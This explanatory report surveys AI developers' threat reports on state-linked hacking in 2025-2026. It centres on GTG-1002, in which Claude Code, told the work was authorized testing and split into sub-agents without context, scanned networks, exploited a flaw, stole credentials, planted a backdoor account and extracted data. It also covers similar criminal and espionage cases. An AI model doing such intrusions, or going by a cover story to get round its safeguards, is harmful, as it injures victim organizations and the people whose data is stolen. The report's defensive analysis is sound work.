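# State-linked hacking campaigns run largely by AI models, as reported by model developers in 2025

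## What the developers' reports are and the terms needed to read them

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by the American company Anthropic in November 2025, reports that hackers were using the company's AI model, Claude, that September to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, attributes it to the Chinese state, and says it targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. The company estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

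A threat report is a developer's published account of how people misused its models and what it did in response. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing them in February 2024. By the October release of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts, including ones used for hacking, scams and covert propaganda. Its case studies describe, in order, who the users seem to be, what they asked for, what the model produced, and what harm followed as far as the company can tell. In most cases, OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies or the authorities. Some reports also include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as addresses or file signatures that others can use to look for the same attacker.

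Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers eight months of activity and presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Cases selected this way can't show how common AI-run intrusions are.

The same report explains that GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal name for an actor that abuses AI. The number after it does not identify the people involved. Anthropic states separately who it believes they are and how confident it is. Here, a state-linked group means hackers who an investigator believes, strongly or weakly, work for or with a government. In the shorter web version of its November 2025 report, Anthropic has "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI was more guarded in October 2025 about some Korean-language accounts. Their working hours, language and themes fitted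 what security firms know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution independently.

### What a developer can and cannot see

A developer sees what passes through its own service, including the prompts users type, the text the model writes, the instructions the model sends to other software (tool calls) and the results that come back. It also sees the timing and volume of this activity, from which an investigator can often tell a person typing from a program sending requests. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI argues that this gives AI companies a unique vantage point, because the same user may bring many parts of an operation to one model. For example, while investigating accounts with possible North Korean links, its staff found the users debugging code that contained previously unknown web addresses for malicious files. OpenAI submitted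 the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the files.

A developer can only infer what happens outside its own service. The same report describes users who debugged code for a tool to monitor social media, apparently for the Chinese security services. The code used a model from Meta, and OpenAI had no way to learn whether anyone ever ran it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user later came back with status reports to edit.

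Some use of AI models leaves no trace with any developer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers can run capable open-weight models, which anyone may download, entirely offline and outside any oversight. They also caution that attacks may grow more frequent while attackers adopt AI, but incident and threat reports rarely show that AI caused the increase.

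How much a developer can see of the victim's side depends on what the model was doing. If a user asks a chatbot for malware and deploys it elsewhere, the developer sees the code but not what happens next. If the model runs commands inside a victim's network, their output passes through the developer's service, where the developer can read it. GTG-1002 worked in the second way, so Anthropic had better evidence than most earlier threat reports could draw on, though it was still incomplete. Claude's summaries sometimes overstated its findings and listed stolen passwords that did not work, so they are weaker evidence than the raw output. Anthropic also has evidence suggesting that the group handed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions. What those teams did would appear only in the victims' own records, if it was recorded at all.

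### The stages of an intrusion

Threat reports are written for readers who know how a break-in normally goes. In an invented example, a foreign intelligence service wants the designs of an unreleased pump from a company called Larkfield Pumps. The company has a public website, a customer database and a file server that holds the designs.

Its hackers begin with reconnaissance, finding out which of Larkfield's machines can be reached from the internet, what software those machines run and who works there. Then they need first access, a way in, which they might get through a flaw in the website's software or from an employee who types a password into a fake login page. If they get in through the website, they control one web server, but the pump designs aren't on it.

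The server does have credentials, which are the passwords, keys and certificates that people and programs use to prove who they are. The website has to log in to the customer database, so the database password is stored in a settings file. The hackers copy it (credential theft) and log in. They find that one of the database's accounts belongs to an engineer, whose password also works on the file server. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The hackers may not need any more software flaws, because they can now log in with valid credentials. Larkfield's staff will have trouble noticing them for the same reason.

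The attackers could still lose access if Larkfield changed a password or repaired its website, so they create an extra administrator account that nobody at Larkfield knows about. This step is called persistence. The last step is exfiltration, which means copying the stolen data out of the victim's network. Spies would usually stop there, whereas an extortion gang would go on to lock the files or threaten to publish them.

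Real intrusions are less orderly. Hackers have to explore and collect passwords again on each new machine, and they may set up persistence early in case they lose access to the first server.

Investigators describe these steps in the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims, called tactics, and their methods, called techniques. MITRE, an American non-profit organization, maintains the catalogue and explains a tactic as the "why" of a technique. Under the tactic Lateral Movement, for instance, the adversary "is trying to move through your environment". In April 2026, the part of the catalogue that covers ordinary company networks had 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). That release split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, so slightly older reports list 14 tactics.

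The ATT&CK catalogue lets people compare cases that different companies describe in different words, but it is a poor guide to how much a model did. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking-related activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques, and several accounts that the study rated low-risk used more than 30. Yet GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, 100. The study attributes the difference to the group's use of an AI agent to link the techniques together and decide what to do next. The version of ATT&CK it used had no entry for this use of an agent. An ATT&CK table for Larkfield would look the same whether a person or a model had picked the engineer's account as the next one to try. MITRE has since begun to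 add AI entries, and its October *Updates* (2026) list new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

### A model that runs commands

A chatbot answers questions, and the person using it takes every action and sets the pace. For example, a hacker attacking Larkfield's web server could ask a chatbot where websites usually keep their database passwords, read the answer, type a command, get an error, paste the error back and ask again.

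An agentic coding tool lets a model run commands and read the results by itself instead of only giving advice. GTG-1002 used one called Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Overview* describes as reading a programmer's code, editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that without tools the model can only reply with text. With tools, it can use each result to decide what to do next. Software developers use this to have a model write a program, test it, read the error message and fix the fault while they do something else, but an attacker can use the same process to try a password on one machine after another.

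Whether a model executes commands or only suggests them matters for judging any claim about AI in hacking. In the three hacking cases that open OpenAI's October 2025 report, the users mostly wanted ChatGPT's help with writing, such as debugging code or polishing deceptive emails. OpenAI says explicitly that nobody used its models to execute the attacker's tools in the first case, which involved a Russian-speaking malware developer. In GTG-1002, by contrast, Claude executed the commands as well as suggesting them, according to Guru and colleagues.

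One model in one loop would still lose track of its progress in a long operation against many targets. Attackers therefore build scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its progress and decides which task comes next. Scaffolding often splits a job among sub-agents, separate runs of the model that each do one part. At Larkfield, one sub-agent might list the machines on the network while another tests whether a password works, and neither prompt would need to mention the pump designs. The scaffolding would collect both results and assign the next tasks.

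Many developers connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A small program called an MCP server sits between the model and a tool such as a web browser or a network scanner. It gives the model a description of what the tool can do, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Companies use MCP for legitimate work, such as letting models search their documents or calendars. GTG-1002 used it to attach ordinary security tools, most of them open source. Anthropic found little custom malware in the operation, and the group's own programming mainly connected existing parts. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, public frameworks that anyone can download now reproduce much of this connecting code, or scaffolding.

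Scaffolding can also make the model stop at an approval point, where it waits for a human decision before continuing, such as before moving from examining a website to breaking into it. Anthropic's reports call some of these points "authorization", which is awkward because the word has another, more important meaning in this field.

### Permission

Penetration testing is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and companies buy it routinely. Larkfield might pay testers to do nearly everything described above. They would scan the same machines, exploit the same flaw in the website, find the same password in the settings file and try it on the database. Then they would write a report, and Larkfield would repair the faults. Testers and attackers also use the same tools, which is why GTG-1002 could rely on standard ones.

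The tester, unlike the criminal, has the owner's consent, usually in a contract that says which systems the testers may attack, when, and how far they may go. A model that looks at Larkfield's web server sees the same open ports and software versions whether or not Larkfield has agreed to the test, so it can only go by what the operator tells it. An authorization claim is an operator's statement to the model that the owner of the target has permitted the work. GTG-1002's operators made one when they presented the intrusions as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm.

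Someone with a record of legitimate security work can also be an attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an attacker who extorted software companies and claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them, under programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

Smaller requests are even harder to judge. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. It says it therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour over time instead of judging single exchanges.

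### Power-seeking behaviour

Researchers who worry about AI systems escaping human control use "power-seeking behaviour" to mean gaining access, resources, control or staying power that widens what an agent can do later.

An intrusion consists largely of such steps. The spies at Larkfield want the pump designs, and they want a web server, a database password or a spare administrator account only for what it makes possible next. MITRE defines its tactics in much the same way, for example as the adversary trying to gain higher-level permissions or to maintain a foothold. A model that carries out an intrusion from end to end will therefore do many things that fit the definition, including some that would alarm its developer if the model did them unasked. The definition covers only what an agent does, and the hidden administrator account gives the same control over Larkfield's network whether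 a human operator ordered it or the model thought of it.

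## Adviser, malware component or operator: the roles models played in reported intrusions

In the intrusions that developers reported in 2025 and 2026, AI models played three broad roles. As an adviser, a model answers questions and writes code, and a person decides what to run. As a malware component, it supplies commands to a malicious program on a victim's machine, and the program runs whatever it receives. As an operator, the model itself runs commands against the target, as Claude did in GTG-1002.

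Spies who wanted the designs from Larkfield, the invented pump company, could ask a model acting as an adviser how to search a file server. They could infect the engineer's laptop with malware that gets its copying commands from a model. Or they could give the engineer's password to a model acting as an operator and check the next morning what it had collected.

GTG-1002 is the only state-linked case reported in 2025 in which a model ran most of an intrusion. One Russian group built a model into its malware, and the other state-linked groups used models as advisers. In the year's only other case of a model acting as operator, GTG-2002, the attacker was a criminal.

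### State-linked groups that wanted advice

OpenAI's reports are a useful check on this because they come from a different company and describe users of a different model. The hacking case in OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (February 2025) involves accounts with possible links to two North Korean groups. The users wanted help debugging freely available code that guesses passwords for remote logins. They also researched remote-control software and ways to trick cryptocurrency investors into revealing sensitive information (phishing). According to OpenAI, the model either refused or offered nothing novel.

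OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), published in June, describes accounts that used infrastructure related to APT5 and APT15, two groups that others publicly attribute to China. (APT, for "advanced persistent threat", is the security industry's label for skilled, long-running groups that usually work for a state.) The users had ChatGPT troubleshoot their systems, look up public information on American special forces and military satellite equipment, and modify scripts that scan servers and try passwords. One of them researched how to automate penetration testing by sending a network scanner's output to a model, having the model write the next command, and sending back the result. A model acting as an operator works in this same loop, which OpenAI described three months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The outputs OpenAI lists include penetration-testing scripts written to call its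 own models, but it reports no intrusion that used them and mentions no refusals.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), part of the October report, describes Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that other security firms were tracking. Their targets, including Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks, fitted Chinese intelligence priorities. ChatGPT wrote phishing emails for them in Chinese, English and Japanese and helped with software for controlling infected machines. The users were competent but not sophisticated. They discussed fine points of encryption but protected their traffic with a simple fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures. OpenAI thinks ChatGPT helped them make fewer language errors and fix failures faster. They also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI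 couldn't confirm whether they went ahead.

OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests in the October cases, but users still got useful code. The model refused when the Russian-speaking malware developer, who seems to have belonged to a criminal group, asked directly for exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a program that records keystrokes. The developer then asked for parts that looked harmless on their own, such as code for handling browser passwords, and OpenAI thinks they were probably assembled elsewhere.

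OpenAI found no evidence in any of these cases that its models gave users novel capabilities. It describes people generating text and code with the models to use elsewhere, and it describes no model operating inside a victim's network.

In the longest campaign described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), a Chinese attacker used Claude against targets in Vietnam for nine months. Claude wrote tools for scanning Vietnamese address ranges and attacking websites, improved the attacker's password guessing, analysed scan results and planned lateral movement. Anthropic considers the attacker's methods, language and choice of targets consistent with Chinese APT groups, but it names no agency.

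In the Vietnam campaign, Claude helped with 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics then in use, almost as many as in GTG-1002. But Anthropic describes Claude's role in the Vietnam campaign as assistant and consultant to an attacker who already knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases well. The attacker appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. If so, a campaign in which the model was only an adviser was one of the more damaging reported that year.

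Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a similar case, in which a suspected China-linked actor used the Gemini model to scout targets, research phishing, and get help with lateral movement, remote control and exfiltration. Some of this help concerned systems the actor didn't know well, such as cloud infrastructure. At one point the actor had temporary access tokens for machines in Amazon's cloud and asked Gemini how to use them, but a person held the tokens and decided whether to use them.

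Other state-backed groups that autumn also used Google's Gemini as an adviser. A North Korean group tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency, and China's APT41 got help with programming and disguising its code. Iran's APT42 had Gemini write phishing material and tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about people's personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. Another Iranian group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

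### A model inside the malware

APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used a model as a component of its malware. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified new APT28 malware in use against Ukraine and named it PROMPTSTEAL. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, had reported the same program under the name LAMEHUG.

PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the victim follows its steps for making a picture, the program sends requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. It reaches the model through Hugging Face, which hosts such models, probably using stolen access tokens. One request is for commands that collect information about the computer and its network, and another is for commands that copy office documents and PDFs from the victim's folders into one place. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands it receives without checking them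 and sends the collected material to the attackers' server.

The model has little to decide in this arrangement. The attackers wrote the requests in advance, each asks for a single line of commands, and Google describes no step in which the results go back to the model. An ordinary program could carry the same commands in its own code, and most malware does. The advantage of using a model is presumably that a scanner searching the file for known malicious commands won't find them.

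Google called PROMPTSTEAL the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations, but did not report the number of victims or what the attackers took from them.

Other malware that uses a model has no reported state link. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program also from 2025, had Gemini rewrite its code to get past antivirus software, but it couldn't yet compromise a machine. PROMPTSPY, an Android program described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), is closer to an operator. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, gets back a place to tap or swipe, and makes the gesture. Gemini's reply depends on the current state of the victim's phone, whereas PROMPTSTEAL sends the same requests from every machine.

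### GTG-2002: a criminal with a model as operator

The closest precursor to GTG-1002 is the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025. A criminal whom the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

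The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions as context for every interaction. The file contained a cover story, preferred methods and a checklist for new networks. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which employees connect from outside, and picked out vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it identified the most important servers and extracted several sets of credentials. To evade Windows' built-in antivirus, it disguised a tool that hides network traffic. It also wrote new code to do the tool's job. When the first disguises failed, it supplied others.

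GTG-2002 threatened to publish the stolen files but did not encrypt the victims' copies. Claude sorted through stolen bank details, patient records, Social Security numbers and export-controlled documents, and used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organization with selling the data or pressuring individuals named in it. It also wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, which appeared on victims' machines at startup. Anthropic gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage and as "occasionally exceeding $500,000" in another. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

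Anthropic stresses that the instruction file was only a guide. Claude Code decided how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the demands, and Anthropic says the AI also made decisions about targeting. The criminal left more of the targeting to the model than GTG-1002's operators, who chose the targets themselves.

Claude's role in this case is ambiguous. In the same account, Anthropic says Claude gave "guidance" and "real-time assistance" during the break-ins, which sounds more like an adviser's role, and calls the model both a consultant and an active operator. It doesn't estimate how the work was divided. The sample instructions it published are simulated, and in one of them the criminal supplies the access details and tells the model to move to the next victim once it has finished. Even so, a model that scans networks, extracts credentials and sets the ransom does far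 more than any of the models that advised state-linked groups in 2025.

### State-linked operators after GTG-1002

Other state-linked groups soon tried similar tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how APT31, a group based in China, experimented with Hexstrike, an open-source framework that lets a model call attack tools through MCP. Posing as a security researcher, the group had Gemini analyse test results and ways to bypass website defences for specific American targets, and write plans for further testing. Only this analysis and planning was automated, while people chose the targets and directed the model. Gemini's reported role was therefore still that of an adviser, although the group was experimenting with tools that a model could use as an operator. Google reports no intrusion.

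In February, three months after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, Google also wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, since Google was summarizing what its own analysts had observed and a model can run known techniques without any breakthrough. UNC795, another China-based actor, used Gemini several days a week for help with its intrusion work, but Gemini did not comply with its attempts to build prohibited capabilities.

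By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported that a suspected China-linked actor used Hexstrike and another framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike ran with a memory system that recorded what it had learned about the targets' exposed systems, so the agent could switch between reconnaissance tools on its own. Strix used several agents to find and verify vulnerabilities. Google thinks this combination could scale up with minimal human oversight, but it doesn't describe what people still did, and it doesn't report a break-in. The models acted as operators in the opening stages of an attack, but it isn't known whether they got any further.

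Anthropic's September 2026 report has stronger evidence because its two main espionage cases include completed thefts. Both cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards.

GTG-20006 has the firmest state link among the operator cases of 2026. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Microsoft had traced the group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks to part of Midnight Blizzard, so the link doesn't depend on Anthropic's attribution alone.

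GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and companies that make drones or drone parts. The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned about a product the company had not announced. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In a separate operation against cloud email accounts, it took mail records from at least eight organizations.

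Much of the supporting work ran unattended. AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Other workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

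People still made each targeting decision. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through their networks, but it did so under the group's direction and for only part of the intrusions. Anthropic writes that the human stepped in mostly to adjust the reusable instructions behind the workflows. That description fits the phishing operation better than the work inside victims' networks. Anthropic puts this case in the middle of its range of autonomy, except for the scheduled jobs.

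In the GTG-10007 case, more of the work ran unattended, but the state link is weaker. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. It targeted roughly fifty organizations, including companies in education, energy, finance and healthcare, as well as government agencies in several countries. Two of the operators were undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

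A lead agent divided reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in among many sub-agents. The reconnaissance workflow ran continuously, and each round of findings added targets for the next. Thirteen collection agents gathered public material on a schedule without human involvement, including pages from American military and government websites. Other agents searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in the operators' lab. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month.

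The operators mainly built these workflows, read their output and stepped in when an intrusion began. Claude then listed the machines on the network, collected credentials and used them to reach the next machine. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

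Anthropic says the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't attribute the group to a government. The operators aimed their hands-on work exclusively at victims in China, which doesn't fit easily with a state-run foreign espionage campaign. Anthropic doesn't reconcile this targeting with the records from the Southeast Asian agency, though the automated workflows may have retrieved them. The operators could be state contractors, students building a portfolio or freelancers looking for data to sell.

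The operator role spread, but neither case in Anthropic's report repeats GTG-1002's combination of state links and a largely autonomous model. GTG-20006 has a well-supported link to a state, but people directed the model inside victims' networks. GTG-10007 automated more of its operation, but nobody has shown that it worked for a state.

### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The best evidence for this comes from cases involving criminals and activists. GTG-1002 built its own scaffolding, but several of the later groups used PentAGI, a public framework, or tools derived from it and similar projects.

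GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist, broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations, which included political parties and media outlets. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, ran an open-source testing platform whose agents found and exploited flaws in live websites without supervision. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic places both actors at the most autonomous end of its range, along with a criminal data-theft operation. It ranks the Russian spies of GTG-20006 as less autonomous.

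Other companies have found similar setups. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a framework that TrendAI, a security company, found in use in October. Attackers may not need a downloadable framework. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal built one from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and instruction files, and used it to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours.

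Google's tone had changed by November 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, which favoured speed over stealth and left noisy traces. Language alone doesn't show that these hackers worked for the Russian state, or that the Chinese-speaking GTG-10007 worked for the Chinese state.

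The spread of these frameworks makes it harder to establish whether a state is behind a campaign. Investigators used to treat a large, sophisticated campaign as a sign that a government was paying for it. Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible, because one person with a model can now run attacks on dozens of victims. Investigators have to rely more on the choice of targets, the attackers' language and infrastructure, and similarities to known groups.

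A model's role also does not reliably indicate how much damage an intrusion did. Anthropic says people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its September report, and the Vietnam campaign, which used a model only for advice, may have reached a country's telecommunications providers. In the table, "none reported" means that the company described no completed break-in or theft, though some may still have occurred.

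| Case | Reported | Model's role | State link | Harm the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts tied to two North Korean groups | February 2025 | Adviser | Possible, North Korea | None reported |
| Accounts tied to APT5 and APT15 | June 2025 | Adviser | China, by others' public attribution | None reported |
| Vietnam campaign | August 2025 | Adviser | Consistent with Chinese APT groups | Apparent compromise of telecom, government and agricultural systems |
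| GTG-2002 | August 2025 | Operator | None, a criminal | Data theft and ransom demands; at least 17 organizations potentially affected |
| Chinese-language phishing accounts | October 2025 | Adviser | Consistent with Chinese intelligence priorities | None reported |
| Korean-language accounts | October 2025 | Adviser | Consistent with North Korea, not attributed | None reported |
| Gemini user with cloud access tokens | November 2025 | Adviser | Suspected, China | No theft reported |
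| PROMPTSTEAL (APT28) | November 2025 | Malware component | Russia | Live use against Ukraine; no victim count |
| GTG-1002 | November 2025 | Operator | China, high confidence | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| APT31 with Hexstrike | February 2026 | Adviser, while testing an operator's tools | China | None reported |
| Hexstrike and Strix user | May 2026 | Operator for reconnaissance and flaw-finding | Suspected, China | None reported |
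| GTG-20006 | September 2026 | Operator under human direction, with some unattended jobs | Russia, consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Theft of drone technology, email and over 300,000 identity records |
| GTG-10007 | September 2026 | Operator, with people joining the break-ins | Not attributed; Chinese-speaking | Theft of student and citizen records; access to a retailer's live systems |

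## How the 2025 espionage campaign was run, step by step

Before GTG-1002 could attack anyone with Claude, people had to build the software that would run the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part of the operation. Building the software took scripting, setting up servers and a lot of other programming. Once it was ready, an operator could enter a target, click a button and leave most of the work to Claude until a person had to make a decision.

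### The attack framework

Anthropic calls this software an attack framework. It was scaffolding built for intrusions, and Larkfield, the invented pump company, can show how it worked.

An operator enters Larkfield's name or network as a target. Orchestration software, the part of the scaffolding that manages the stages of the attack, starts a reconnaissance job. Claude sub-agents each receive a small part of this job and call the tools they need through MCP servers. The orchestration software uses their results to write the next requests. When a stage is finished, the software starts the next one or waits for a person's approval.

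Anthropic lists five kinds of tool server in the framework the attackers used. One let Claude run commands on machines set aside for penetration testing. The others controlled a web browser, analysed code, ran standard tests on suspected flaws, and listened for signals confirming that an exploit had worked. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, a free operating system with common penetration-testing tools built in. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry based on Anthropic's account, lists the testing machines under a technique for hijacked servers, but Anthropic calls them only "dedicated" and doesn't say where the group got them.

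Anthropic's account is unclear about who or what divided up the work. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks for the sub-agents. In the next, Claude carries out single technical actions inside a larger system, and that system's own logic tracks the attack, moves it from phase to phase and combines the results. Both could be true if one run of Claude planned the tasks within a stage while ordinary software managed the stages. How the work was divided affects how much Claude could have known. Anthropic says the sub-agents worked without the broader malicious context, but a run of Claude that planned a whole break-in at Larkfield would have seen far more of that context than a run that tested one password.

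The group also divided the work among accounts, as Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, told Congress in December 2025. His testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), describes a network of many accounts, each using separate instances of Claude for parts of the attacks on different targets. The framework could therefore work on several organizations at once, and no single account carried out the whole campaign.

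### Phases 1 and 2: choosing targets and scouting them

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets with almost no involvement from Claude. The initial list included major technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic hasn't named any of them. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham described about 30 systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies", which suggests that the government agencies were not American, though some of the companies may have been. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner nevertheless described the campaign as an attack on the United States.

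The operators also had to get Claude to take part, so they presented the intrusions as authorized defensive testing. The framework then started reconnaissance against several targets at once.

In phase 2, Claude received a target and an instruction to find out what was there. It used browser automation and other tools to catalogue the organization's systems, study how users logged in and look for possible weaknesses. It kept separate notes for each target and catalogued hundreds of services at some of them. It returned a summary of its findings, including which databases looked most valuable, and an operator decided whether to go on. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not begin the next step, penetration testing, until a person had reviewed its findings.

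The numbered phases overlapped. Anthropic's main example of reconnaissance comes from one of the successful break-ins, where Claude mapped the victim's internal network across several ranges of addresses and identified databases and job-scheduling platforms as high-value systems. An outsider normally can't see such systems, so Claude must already have had some access. At Larkfield, the hackers would scout once from the internet and again from inside the web server.

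### Phase 3: finding and exploiting a flaw

In Phase 3, the attackers used the list of exposed systems to try to gain a foothold inside the target. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Claude began by scanning the target's systems and listing their services. It found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on the outsider's behalf, often to internal machines that the outsider can't reach directly. Claude researched ways to exploit the flaw, wrote custom code to do so and planned the steps of the attack. It checked that the attack worked using callbacks, which are responses sent to a system the attackers are watching. Then it wrote a report with its findings and recommendations.

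The operator read the report and approved the use of the exploit. Claude used it to get in and established a foothold. It then listed internal services and found administrators' login pages and the addresses from which cloud machines fetch information about themselves.

The operator gave approval after Claude had already tested its exploit and received responses showing that it worked. If the target were Larkfield, the company's web server would have run an attacker's command before any person agreed to a break-in, and Larkfield's security staff would surely count that as an attack. "Approving exploitation" therefore meant deciding whether to use a working exploit to enter the network.

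Anthropic doesn't say how many operations the time ranges come from, or whether the example follows one real intrusion or combines several. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but Anthropic says little about these failures, so it is unclear whether Claude usually found no usable flaw, its exploits didn't work, or operators chose not to continue.

### Phase 4: using stolen credentials

Once inside the network, and with an operator's approval, Claude began collecting credentials. It queried internal services and extracted authentication certificates, which programs use to prove their identity, from configuration files. It then tried these credentials on other systems in the network, including databases, logging systems, stores of packaged software and the interfaces that connect the company's programs. From the results, it worked out which credentials opened which systems and how much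 access each one gave.

The output was a map of the network and a way to move through it. After people picked the organization, Claude chose which machines within it to target, using each successful login to find more systems to try. Anthropic calls this "self-directed targeting".

Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement. Most used it to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware or disguising it. Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high risk score, but the two aren't independent because the score partly reflects how much the model contributed to the harm.

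### Phase 5: extracting the data

With working credentials, Claude could log in to databases and collect their contents. Anthropic says Claude acted most autonomously in this phase. At one technology company, the operators had Claude query databases and other systems, extract data, find proprietary information in it and sort the findings by intelligence value. In other intrusions, it extracted user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data.

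In the second timed example, a database extraction, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in with a stolen credential, mapped the structure of the database and queried the tables of user accounts. It extracted account details and password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a backdoor account so the group could return. It then downloaded the results, searched them for useful intelligence, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. The operator reviewed the findings only after these steps, and approved the "final exfiltration targets".

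By that point, Claude had already created the backdoor account and downloaded the data. Anthropic writes that the download went to a "local system", which could mean one of the group's own machines or a machine inside the victim's network. MITRE ATT&CK lists the data as staged on local systems before exfiltration, which matches the second reading. Even then, some of the data had probably left the network before the operator approved anything, because Claude has to read material to judge its value, and whatever it reads passes through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also observed far more data going into the model than text coming out, which is consistent with Claude reading stolen files.

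So the last approval probably controlled less than its name implies. Anthropic elsewhere describes it as a decision about the "scope and retention" of what the group took. An operator who rejected some of the stolen data at this stage could keep the group from storing it, but could not undo the theft.

### Phase 6: records for the next session and the next team

Phase 6 ran alongside the other phases, because Claude kept written records throughout the campaign. It used plain text files to record the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had collected, the techniques it had used and how far each attack had progressed. Anthropic does not describe any human involvement in producing these records.

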